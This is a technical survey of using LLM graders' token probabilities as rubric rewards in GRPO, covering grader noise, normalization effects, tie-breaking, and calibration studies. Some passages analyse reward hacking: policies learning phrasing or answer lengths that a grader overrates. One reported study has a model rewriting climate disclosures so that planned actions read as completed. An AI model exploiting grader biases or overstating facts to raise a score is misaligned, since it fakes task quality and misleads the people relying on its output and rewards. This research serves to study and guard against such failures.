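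| | $\rho$ | 1 verdict | 5 verdicts | 25 verdicts | $p$ itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same $p$ everywhere | 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0 |
| $p$ of 0.9 or 0.025 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

One verdict per criterion isn't enough to distinguish these graders. Five verdicts remove most of the first grader's error variance but very little of the second's. A token probability corresponds to the limit of infinitely many samples, so one call reduces the error as far as repeated sampling can, but no further.

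Errors can also be correlated across criteria, such as when a response's confident tone pushes up the verdicts on several criteria at once. The general variance formula from Dash and colleagues adds the covariance of every pair of criteria. If all pairs have the same correlation, the result has the form above with $K$ in place of $J$. With a correlation of 0.3, eight criteria reduce the variance only as much as 2.6 independent ones would.

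GRPO removes a repeated error when it affects every rollout in a group equally. If the grader wrongly passes every rollout in a group on the dosing criterion, each reward rises by 5/16, the mean rises by the same amount, and no advantage changes. The criterion provides no signal for that prompt, but the error does no harm. The harmful errors differ between rollouts for the same prompt. They depend on how the response is written, which training changes.

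### Policy gradients with a noisy verifier

Several papers since late 2025 analyze how such errors affect the update. They mostly study a single pass/fail reward in mathematics or programming, with the same two rates $t$ and $f$. Not all of their results hold under GRPO's normalization.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an expected noisy reward of $f + (t-f)r$, where $r$ is the true reward. The constant $f$ contributes nothing to the policy gradient on average, so the expected update points in the right direction but is shorter by the factor $t-f$. Subtracting the group mean preserves the direction exactly and shortens the update by a further factor of $1 - 1/G$ for a group of $G$ rollouts. This exact result does not cover dividing by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the same random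 verdicts as the rewards.

The group of four from the bicarbonate example illustrates the effect of the division. Its only uncertain verdict is on Response B's dose, with $p$ = 0.7.

| | Response A | Response B | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted, averaged over draws | 0.211 | 0.242 | −0.227 |
| Mean subtracted, using $p$ | 0.211 | 0.242 | −0.227 |
| Also divided, averaged over draws | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.97 |
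| Also divided, using $p$ | 0.93 | 1.07 | −1.00 |

Soft verdicts and random draws give the same advantages on average if GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing makes the averages differ, because a failed draw for Response B also shrinks the standard deviation and so inflates every response's advantage. Equal expected rewards therefore do not guarantee equal expected updates in GRPO, although the gap in this example is small.

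El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, get a result that includes the division by using the standard deviation over all possible rollouts instead of the one in a finite group. For each prompt, the gradient keeps its direction and shrinks by

$$(t-f)\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and noisy rewards. One reward model they measured had $t$ = 0.676 and $f$ = 0.216. With those rates, the factor is 0.46 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 0.31 for one that it solves one time in ten. Direction survives within each prompt, but noise takes more weight away from the hardest and easiest prompts than from those in the middle.

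Correcting rewards for known error rates mostly has no effect in GRPO. The usual correction replaces a reward $r$ with $(r-f)/(t-f)$, where $t$ and $f$ are the grader's true and false positive rates. This makes the reward right on average, but standardization then cancels the shift and the scaling. Likewise, a linear recalibration of soft verdicts changes nothing if all criteria share it, but a nonlinear one, or one that differs between criteria, can have an effect.

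That cancellation lets us check how reliable the accuracy figures are. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using the ordinary correction and keeping the division, which should match uncorrected GRPO. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. By their own invariance argument, the fall looks more like variation between runs, though they interpret it as a sign that correcting the mean alone does harm. Variation that large makes it hard to interpret the gains of just under 3 points from their full correction.

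**Slower learning or a worse result.** Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether noise merely slows training or changes where it ends. Let $b$ be the policy's probability of giving a wrong answer and $D = t - f$. (They call this quantity $J$, which here counts samples.) Under GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $D/\sigma$, with $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noisy reward, and with learning rate $\eta$ this leads to

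$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{D}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2.$$

If $D$ is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero during training, however noisy the grader is. If $D$ is negative, the share rises toward one, and if $D$ is zero, it has no systematic trend. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial noise, training improved the model when $D$ was positive and degraded it when $D$ was negative.

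El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise strictly lowers final accuracy, which seems to contradict Rad and colleagues' result. The results differ because El Mansouri and colleagues' objective penalizes moving away from the starting model, while Rad and colleagues' equation omits this penalty. When the penalty is fixed, it balances a weaker reward signal earlier. In El Mansouri and colleagues' runs without the division, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% on grade-school mathematics with clean rewards, 71.1% with 5% false passes and 15% false fails, and 48.4% with 40% false passes and 50% false fails. These scores fit their prediction, but because the runs were finite, slower progress could also explain them.

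**Errors that depend on the response.** Both results assume that the error rates are the same for every response. To see what happens otherwise, write the grader's probability as

$$p = f + (t-f)\,Y + e,$$

where $e$ is the part of the error specific to this response. The expected update, before any division, then gains a term that raises the average of $e$ under the policy. In other words, training teaches the policy to write in whatever way the grader overrates. Random draws and soft verdicts have the same $e$, so switching from one to the other gives no protection. Rounding has a different $e$: the error drops to zero when $p$ falls on the correct side of one half and grows to a full 1 when it doesn't.

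A test by Cai and colleagues suggests that a positive $D$ is not enough in this case. They set the false positive rate to 20% and made the false negative rate depend on the answer's format, 5% for some formats and 45% for others. $D$ was therefore at least 0.35 for every format, so the equation from Rad and colleagues predicts learning. Yet training without correcting for the noise lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Cai and colleagues computed each flip from the text of the response, so grading the same answer again would have returned the same mistake.

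*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a milder failure with test suites that naturally accept some faulty programs. In a preregistered comparison with positive $D$, the share of false positives drifted downward in one of the three families tested, as the theory predicts, but stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long. Close to half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could predict without running any code. An average error rate hides this concentration, and the same could easily happen with a rubric whose weak point is one vaguely worded criterion.

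### Ties and magnified differences

Suppose the rewards of eight rollouts can differ only on one criterion, and the grader's probability $p$ of passing it is 0.9 for every rollout. If each grade is drawn at random with that probability, all eight pass 43% of the time. The rewards then tie and the group provides no update, which is right because the rollouts are equally good. In almost all of the other 57% of cases, the policy learns from differences due only to chance. Rounding $p$ or using it directly as the grade produces a tie every time.

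When the grader's probabilities range from 0.80 to 0.95, rounding them still produces a tie, but soft verdicts rank the rollouts. If the grader's confidence tracks quality, soft verdicts let training continue on prompts where hard verdicts no longer provide a signal.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* breaks ties using only hard verdicts. It estimates each criterion's difficulty and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones, then infers a quality score from the pattern of passes and fails. Its Theorem 2 sets a limit on this approach. If the verdicts are independent, no way of combining them can exceed a certain signal-to-noise ratio for small differences in quality, and fixed rubric weights can't reach that limit at every quality level when the criteria differ. The limit does not apply to a grader's probability, which is not a function of the hard verdicts.

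Breaking ties has a price in GRPO. A group with rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91 has a mean of 0.905 and a standard deviation of 0.005. Its advantages are the same as those of a group split between complete failure and complete success:

| Rewards | Mean subtracted | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 | −0.005, −0.005, +0.005, +0.005 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
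| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined, usually set to 0 |

After the rewards' differences from the group mean are divided by the group's standard deviation, the squared advantages in a group of $G$ rollouts add up to $G$, unless all the rewards are equal, in which case every advantage is zero. Even the smallest difference between rewards is therefore enough to move a group from no weight to full weight.

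Late in training, dividing soft rewards by each group's standard deviation can change which prompts contribute most to the update. Suppose a batch contains 32 prompts. On 24 of them, every rollout passes every criterion, and the soft rewards have a standard deviation of 0.005 within each group. On the other eight, the rollouts really differ, and the standard deviation is 0.15. Under hard verdicts, the 24 groups tie and contribute nothing. Under soft verdicts, they account for 75% of the total squared advantage with the division and about 0.3% without it.

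The effect on the policy depends on whether the small differences come from noise or bias. For example, the unstable token probabilities that Thelwall and Yang found could give two copies of the same response advantages of +1 and −1. This noise has no consistent direction, so it mostly wastes updates. But a small, steady preference for some phrasing would favor that phrasing in every group, and GRPO would reinforce it at full strength.

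The simplest remedy is to leave out the division by the group's standard deviation, as Dr.GRPO does. This variant only subtracts the group mean, and it also drops a correction for response length. A reward difference of 0.01 then has a hundredth of the effect of a difference of 1. However, real but small improvements also count for less, as do prompts on which only one rollout succeeds.

The format-dependent test by Cai and colleagues offers some indirect support. One of their corrections raised the average score to 31.2%, compared with 17.6% for uncorrected training. This correction applied $(r-f)/(t-f)$ and subtracted the average of the other rollouts, but did not divide by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes the offset, so the corrected run differed from ordinary GRPO only in a constant scale and the missing division. The comparison can't separate the effects of those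 two changes, but it suggests that the normalization hurt training more than the lack of an error estimate did.

A developer who wants to keep the division can add a constant to the standard deviation before dividing. Implementations already add a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.1, the 0.90/0.91 group would get advantages of about ±0.05, while the group split between 0 and 1 would still get ±0.83. The developer could instead skip every group whose rewards spread less than some threshold. Grading the same rollouts twice gives a reasonable threshold, because differences smaller than those between the two gradings carry little information. However, regrading detects only random noise, not a grader's consistent preference for a phrase. A threshold high enough to exclude that preference would also discard groups in which the small difference was real.

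## Tests on fixed responses

Soft verdicts separate responses that hard verdicts leave tied, but this helps only if those differences reflect quality. Researchers can check this without training a policy by grading responses that people have already rated or compared, then seeing whether the soft or the hard scores agree better with the human labels.

The best-known early result is G-Eval's correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. Liu and colleagues measured it for their whole procedure, including the grader and its list of evaluation steps, so it doesn't isolate the effect of probability weighting. The choice of grader alone can change the correlation a lot. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) computed expected ratings of summary coherence with five open models. The correlation with human ratings ranged from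 0.136 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.464 for Qwen2.5-14B.

A cleaner test keeps the grader and the responses fixed and changes only how the score is computed from the token probabilities. Thelwall and Yang ran such a test with GPT-4o-mini on 96,800 journal articles. The national assessment of these articles had destroyed their individual scores, so Thelwall and Yang used each department's average score as a proxy for quality. Weighting ratings by token probability slightly raised their correlation with this proxy.

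In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had the same model rate climate disclosures from 1,416 European companies from 1 to 5. They also got better results from the expected rating than from the single rating the model wrote. However, most expected ratings were close to whole numbers, because one rating usually had nearly all the probability.

### The expected rating against the most probable one

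Wang and colleagues ran a much broader comparison with GPT-4o and three small open models, one of which (Prometheus-2-7B) was built for grading. They used 2,985 response pairs from RewardBench, divided into chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all the human judges agreed. The grader rated each response separately on a scale from 1 to 9. A method earned one point for scoring the preferred response higher, half a point for a tie, and nothing for the wrong order.

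The table shows the resulting accuracy on RewardBench, in percent:

| Grader | Most probable, with explanation | Expected, with explanation | Most probable, no explanation | Expected, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Wang and colleagues also tried two formats in which the grader receives both responses at once and either scores both or names the better one. Across the four graders, three formats, two prompting styles and five test sets, the mean beat the most probable verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

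That count overstates how much of the evidence applies to rubric grading. In the two-response formats, the grader judges each pair twice, once in each order, because graders tend to favor a position. For the most probable verdict, Wang and colleagues took a verdict from each order and then combined the two, but for the mean they combined the probabilities first. They later tried both ways of combining with each method, using Llama-3.1-8B to name the better response or declare a tie. Combining the probabilities first raised the most probable verdict's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, while the mean scored 73.2% either way. Opposite verdicts cancel out even when one preference is stronger, but combining the probabilities first preserves that difference.

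Rating one response at a time avoids this complication and is the format closest to a rubric. In the published results for that format, the expected rating performed better in 33 of the 40 cases, including 19 of the 20 without a written explanation.

### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

The expected rating could win by ordering more pairs correctly, or just by ordering pairs that the most probable rating leaves tied. Wang and colleagues separated these two effects for graders that wrote no explanation:

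| Scale and grader | Benchmark | Pairs tied under the most probable rating | Expected rating's accuracy on those pairs | Its gain on the other pairs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9, GPT-4o | RewardBench | 17% | 72% | 0.1 |
| 1 to 9, Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 35% | 69% | 0.2 |
| 1 to 9, GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 21% | 62% | 0.2 |
| 1 to 9, Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 45% | 71% | 1.0 |
| 1 to 99, GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 22% | 67% | 0.7 |
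| 1 to 99, Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 26% | 65% | 3.0 |

On the 1-to-9 scale, nearly all the gain from using the expected rating instead of the most probable one comes from breaking ties. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the most probable ratings tie on 17% of the pairs, and each tie is scored as 50% accurate. The expected rating is 72% accurate on those pairs, which accounts for about 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained overall. It is hardly more accurate on the pairs that the most probable rating already separated.

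On the 1-to-99 scale, part of the gain comes from ordering pairs more accurately. For Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, breaking ties adds about 3.9 points, and better ordering of the remaining pairs adds about 2.2. A likely reason for the better ordering is that graders favor round numbers. After an explanation, GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of five a probability of 0.036 on MT-Bench, and the numbers next to it 0.002. When the probability has many separate peaks, a small change in it can move the most probable rating a long way but barely moves the expected rating.

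Rounding the expected rating to a whole number lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 85.2% on the 1-to-9 scale. On the 1-to-99 scale, where rounding creates few ties, it lowered accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.5%.

Breaking ties can help training, since tied groups produce no update. But at 72% accuracy, the expected rating put the wrong response first in 28% of the tied pairs. Suppose a method predicts the winner of each pair as 1 or 0, with 0.5 for a tie. A tie always has a squared error of 0.25, while declaring a winner with 72% accuracy has an average squared error of 0.28. By this measure, declaring a winner is worse than leaving the tie, although a small preference for the likely winner can still reduce the error. GRPO scales up such small preferences when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

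Ties between rollouts may also be harder to break correctly. RewardBench pairs have a manually verified winner, whereas two rollouts from the same policy may be almost equally good. The size of the benefit for a rubric is also unclear, because Wang and colleagues tested overall ratings. A yes/no verdict is coarser than a rating from 1 to 9, but adding up several weighted verdicts already breaks many ties.

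### With and without a written explanation

When Wang and colleagues used the mean to score responses, graders that wrote no explanation did better in 30 of 40 cases. In the one-response format, dropping the explanation raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points when they used the expected rating, but by only 1.4 when they used the most probable rating.

They attribute this to the grader's rating distribution, which narrows once the grader commits to one explanation. The expected rating is then close to the most probable one, so it adds less information.

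This account fits the small graders better than it fits GPT-4o. Dropping the explanation raised GPT-4o's expected-rating accuracy on RewardBench by only 0.6 points and lowered its accuracy on three of the five test sets. Dropping it also made small graders less accurate when they had to name the better of two responses. Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

The lost spread may not have been very informative, either. GPT-4o's spread on MT-Bench correlated only weakly with disagreement among human judges, at 0.24 without an explanation and 0.21 with one.

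Other studies disagree about whether explanations improve grading. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings consistently improved their correlation with human ratings. Chuang and colleagues found that a short explanation made ratings from 1 to 5 worse at separating companies on a list of climate leaders from the rest. The largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions fell from 0.441 to 0.394. An explanation helped slightly when the model compared two disclosures directly.

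These results don't rule out reasoning before a soft verdict. Wang and colleagues used one brief explanation per judgment, and averaging over several would restore some of the spread. Their graders all date from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer models that reason at length.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A probability of "Yes" is closer to a rubric verdict than a rating is. Gulati and Wunder tested this probability on mathematics problems from GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder MATH. Three open models answered each problem and then judged their own answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

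The table also includes the correctness probe that Gulati and Wunder trained on the model's internal activations. The last two columns show the share of all wrong answers that fall in the lowest-scoring 5%.

| Model and problems | AUROC, probability of "Yes" | AUROC, probe | Errors found, probability of "Yes" | Errors found, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26.3% | 48.7% |
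| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 30.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The probability of "Yes" clearly helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but for Llama a wrong answer outscored a correct one in about 30% of comparisons. Gulati and Wunder left hard verdicts out of their main comparison, so these figures don't show how much accuracy the soft verdict adds.

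AUROC also compares answers to different problems, while GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose a grader's probability of "Yes" depended only on how hard the problem looked. The grader could have a good AUROC, because models make more mistakes on hard problems, but it would give every rollout in a group the same score. Testing how well a grader distinguishes between rollouts for the same prompt would require several answers to each problem.

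The probe found more errors than the probability of "Yes" in all six settings, so the activations contain information that the final probability does not. Even with Qwen on GSM8K, where the probe's AUROC was slightly lower, it placed about 43 of the 107 wrong answers in the bottom 5%, compared with 33 for the probability. AUROC averages over the whole ranking and can miss a difference at one end. For a reward, the top of the ranking matters too, because wrong answers there receive the most undeserved credit.

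The probe lost its advantage when Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. Its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and it did worse than the probability of "Yes" in five of six tests. The two datasets also differed in numerical precision and answer-length limits, so the cause is unclear. Still, a probe used as a reward faces a similar risk, because training changes the answers it scores. Xie and colleagues tested this kind of score more directly by using a probe as a training reward.

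### Graders that favor particular numbers

A grader's preference for certain numbers can distort the expected rating as well as the most probable one. Asato and colleagues measure this preference by asking the grader for a random whole number from the rating scale, using ten wordings of the request. They average the probability of each number across the wordings to get $P_{\text{random}}(y)$. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability, $U$. They then correct the grader's rating probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1:

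$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p(y)\left(\frac{U}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and they choose it using labeled examples.

Suppose a grader gives the ratings 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for an expected rating of 4.1. When asked for a random number from 1 to 5, it gives 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, so it overuses 4 and underuses 5. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected probabilities are about 0.19, 0.24 and 0.57, and the expected rating rises to 4.38.

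Asato and colleagues tested the correction with five open graders on four tasks. The table shows averages across the graders for the version that puts the task instructions before the request for a random number.

| Task | Rank correlation, before → after | Mean squared error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of model responses | 0.130 → 0.138 | 1.75 → 1.69 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 → 0.380 | 2.15 → 1.02 |
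| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 → 0.715 | 3.01 → 1.57 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 → 0.617 | 2.86 → 1.21 |

The gains varied widely between graders. On sentence similarity, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.075 to 0.470, which accounts for about four-fifths of the average gain. Three of the other four graders gained less than 0.02. An older correction, which measures the grader's preferences on an empty input such as "N/A", had a higher average correlation on two of the four tasks.

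For reward design, the correlation matters more than the squared error. Much of the drop in squared error may come from moving all the ratings up or down together, which makes no difference to GRPO. The correction also helped least on rating the helpfulness of model responses, the task closest to grading rollouts. On that task, even the uncorrected expected ratings barely correlated with the human scores.

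### When responses adapt to the grader

Tests on fixed responses can show how well a score ranks text that nobody wrote to please the grader. Wang and colleagues did not test their methods in reinforcement learning, and Gulati and Wunder assume that nobody manipulates the answers.

A rare grading error can seem harmless in a test on fixed responses. Suppose 1% of responses contain a phrase that raises the grader's probability of "Yes" without making the response better. The phrase would affect only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs, so the measured accuracy would hardly change. At the start of training with 16 rollouts per prompt, about 15% of groups would contain the phrase. If it raises the reward in those groups, the policy will use it more often, and the accuracy measured earlier will no longer apply to the responses being graded.

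Surface features can also predict the quality of an answer. Gulati and Wunder trained a detector on seven simple features, including an answer's length and number of digits. After training on Llama's GSM8K answers, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.771 on Llama's MATH answers, compared with 0.696 for the model's own probability of "Yes". Such a detector would be easy to exploit as a reward, because a policy can learn to change the length of an answer without making it more correct.

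Chuang and colleagues also tested altered responses. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite disclosures from 100 companies that were not on the leaders' list so that the disclosures sounded greener. The rewriting prompt asked for several of the same qualities as the grading prompt, such as specificity and completeness. Without further limits, the model turned planned actions into completed ones. When told to keep the facts accurate, it mostly made the text clearer and longer or added aspirational language. The rewrites affected direct comparisons between disclosures less than they affected expected ratings. The rewriting model never received its scores, whereas a policy in training gets feedback from the grader at every update.

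## Calibration of grader probabilities

The tests on fixed responses mostly measured whether a soft score ranks the better response higher. A rubric reward adds its scores together, so their values matter as well as their order. If a grader gives 0.9 to each of 100 criteria and the responses meet only 70 of them, the scores add up to 90 instead of 70.

### Reliability tables and calibration error

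To measure calibration, researchers collect verdicts on criteria with trusted labels, sort them into bins by probability, and compare each bin's average probability with the share of criteria that the responses really met. Here is an invented table for 1,000 verdicts:

| Grader's probability | Verdicts | Average probability | Share really met | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
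| 0 to 0.2 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.102 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum of the last column, 0.135 here:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{share met}_b - \text{average probability}_b\,\right|$$

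A grader can have a low ECE without being useful. The responses in the table meet 61% of the criteria overall, so a grader that returned 0.61 every time would have an ECE of zero but would give every response the same score. This constant grader does worse on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Its Brier score is 0.24, compared with about 0.19 for the grader in the table.

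Most studies of graders instead measure whether the grader's confidence in its own verdict matches how often that verdict is right. With this measure, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a grader gives 100 criteria a 0.8, of which 70 are met, and another 100 criteria a 0.2, of which 10 are met. Its passes are right 70% of the time and its fails 90%, so its overall accuracy matches its 80% confidence even though every soft verdict is 0.1 too high. Lenient graders, such as the GPT-4o-mini that Mahmoud and colleagues tested on science criteria, could easily show this pattern.

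### How much calibration a reward needs

Picking the best of several responses only requires scores that rank them correctly. Gulati and Wunder point out that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the choice unchanged, so a grader can be badly overconfident and still select well. GRPO's advantages also depend on the spacing between rewards. Rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If miscalibration moves the middle reward to 0.75, its advantage rises to 0.61, although the order is the same.

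Overall correlations overstate how well a judge ranks responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare model answers. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all responses, but subtracting each prompt's average lowered it to 0.27. Picking the top-scoring response gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

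Part of the problem was coarse scoring. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare the responses in a pair directly, it chose correctly in 78.5% of the tied pairs that had a real winner. The grader could therefore tell apart many responses that it had scored the same. The responses came from different models and system prompts, so rollouts from a single policy could be harder to separate.

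When a reward sums several criteria, their probabilities also need a common scale. Suppose a grader is right 70% of the time on each of two equally weighted criteria. The grader gives calibrated probabilities of 0.7 or 0.3 on the first criterion, but overconfident probabilities of 0.98 or 0.02 on the second.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Reward | Reward if both were calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
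| Response C | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Response D | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The responses should tie, but Response D scores much higher. Moving from fail to pass adds 0.96 to the sum on criterion 2 and only 0.40 on criterion 1, so criterion 2 counts 2.4 times as much despite its equal nominal weight. Passing it can even outweigh passing two calibrated criteria. If a third criterion behaves like the first, a response that passes only the overconfident criterion scores 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.98 = 1.58, and one that passes only the other two scores 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.02 = 1.42.

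Hard verdicts don't have this problem, because every pass counts as 1 and every fail as 0. Unevenly calibrated soft verdicts can therefore produce a worse reward than hard ones, even when the grader's probabilities rank the responses correctly on every criterion.

Some uses need the probabilities themselves to be accurate. A developer who keeps only verdicts with at least 90% confidence expects at most one error in ten, but in the reliability table above, a fifth of the criteria in the top bin are unmet. Errors in the probabilities compound in further calculations. For example, a developer could estimate the chance that a response meets all of ten independent criteria by multiplying their probabilities. If the grader gives each criterion a probability of 0.97, the result is 74%, but if the true probability of each is 0.80, the chance is 11%.

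### What researchers have measured

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tests the setup closest to rubric grading. Seven open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, were given a question, a student's answer and one rubric item, and asked for a yes/no verdict. The answers came from three collections with known labels: RiceChem (long chemistry answers), SciEntsBank (short science answers) and Beetle (short answers about electronics). The verdicts were right roughly 70% to 78% of the time.

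They compared three measures of confidence in the verdict:

- the token probability of the verdict;
- the sample frequency, here the majority's share of five sampled verdicts;
- the stated confidence, a number from 1 to 10 that the grader writes next to its verdict.

Stated confidence had the lowest average ECE, at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for sample frequency and 0.235 for token probability. It also had the lowest ECE on each of the three collections, for both small and large models. Token probability had a lower ECE than sample frequency for the small models but a higher one for the large models.

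The Brier scores show more directly what a soft verdict adds. A hard verdict has a squared error of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its average squared error is the error rate. The table compares this with the reported Brier scores, averaged over the four large models:

| Collection | Token probability: hard → soft | Sample frequency: hard → soft | Stated confidence: hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
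| RiceChem | 0.256 → 0.252 | 0.246 → 0.228 | 0.258 → 0.209 |
| SciEntsBank | 0.219 → 0.216 | 0.217 → 0.204 | 0.217 → 0.183 |
| Beetle | 0.268 → 0.264 | 0.273 → 0.258 | 0.265 → 0.213 |

The large models' token probabilities were saturated, meaning they were almost the same as hard verdicts. Stated confidence looks much better, but most of its gain comes from being less extreme. On RiceChem, replacing every pass with 0.74 and every fail with 0.26, to match the graders' average accuracy, would have lowered the squared error to 0.191, compared with 0.209 for stated confidence. The same calculation also beats stated confidence on the other two collections. For GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated model, the two methods had about the same error. GRPO would treat 0.74 and 0.26 exactly like 1 and 0, because its normalization cancels any shift or scaling that all verdicts share.

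The confidence measures contained some information about which verdicts were right. For the large models, a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one in 62% to 66% of comparisons using token probability, 61% to 64% using stated confidence, and 54% to 56% using sample frequency, with ties counted as half. Stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability, but only about as good at picking out errors.

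Sampling did so poorly because the samples rarely disagreed. All five verdicts matched in 89.5% of cases. Only about three-quarters of the verdicts were right, so at least roughly one in six unanimous verdicts was wrong, even if every split vote was wrong. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7, which makes the samples agree more than they would at temperature 1.

High confidence also makes thresholds hard to use. Across token probabilities and stated confidence combined, 86% of the values were above 0.8. Even the best combination of model and method could accept only about 20% of its verdicts if the error rate was to stay below 5%. A rubric reward with the same rule would ignore most of its criteria.

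**Harder judgments.** Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 graders on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs in which one response is correct and the other subtly wrong. The table shows four of the graders, using the confidence they stated:

| Grader | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8% | 89.2% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0% | 90.3% |
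| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% | 89.0% |

When a grader is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence. For 13 of the 14 graders, this sum is between 82% and 95%. These graders apparently stated nearly the same confidence regardless of their accuracy, so the differences in ECE mostly reflect differences in accuracy. Some accuracies are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring probably counted some unusable or inconsistent answers as wrong, which would also raise the ECE.

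Stated confidence wasn't always better calibrated than token probabilities. It had a lower ECE for GPT-4o (39% against 45%) but a higher one for Mistral-Nemo, a small open model (74% against 65%). For comparisons between two responses, Landesberg found an average calibration error of 0.12 when GPT-5 estimated the probability that one response was better, and 0.27 when he used token probabilities.

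Token probabilities also did better than requested percentages in Thelwall and Yang's test, although that test asked for a whole distribution over four ratings, which is harder to give than confidence in a single verdict. Neither method is better in every case, so a developer would have to test them with the exact prompt and grader.

**Reasoning and post-training.** Longer reasoning has mixed effects on the calibration of stated confidence. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-80B. The reasoning version had a lower ECE on long chemistry answers (0.142 against 0.197) but a higher one on SciEntsBank (0.161 against 0.126) and Beetle (0.198 against 0.132). Switching GPT-OSS-120B between low, medium and high reasoning effort changed its ECE by at most 0.009.

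They also cite earlier evidence that models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4, often state confidence that is better calibrated than their token probabilities. Neither they nor Tian and colleagues compared a grader before and after such training, so their results can't show how much of the saturation the training causes.

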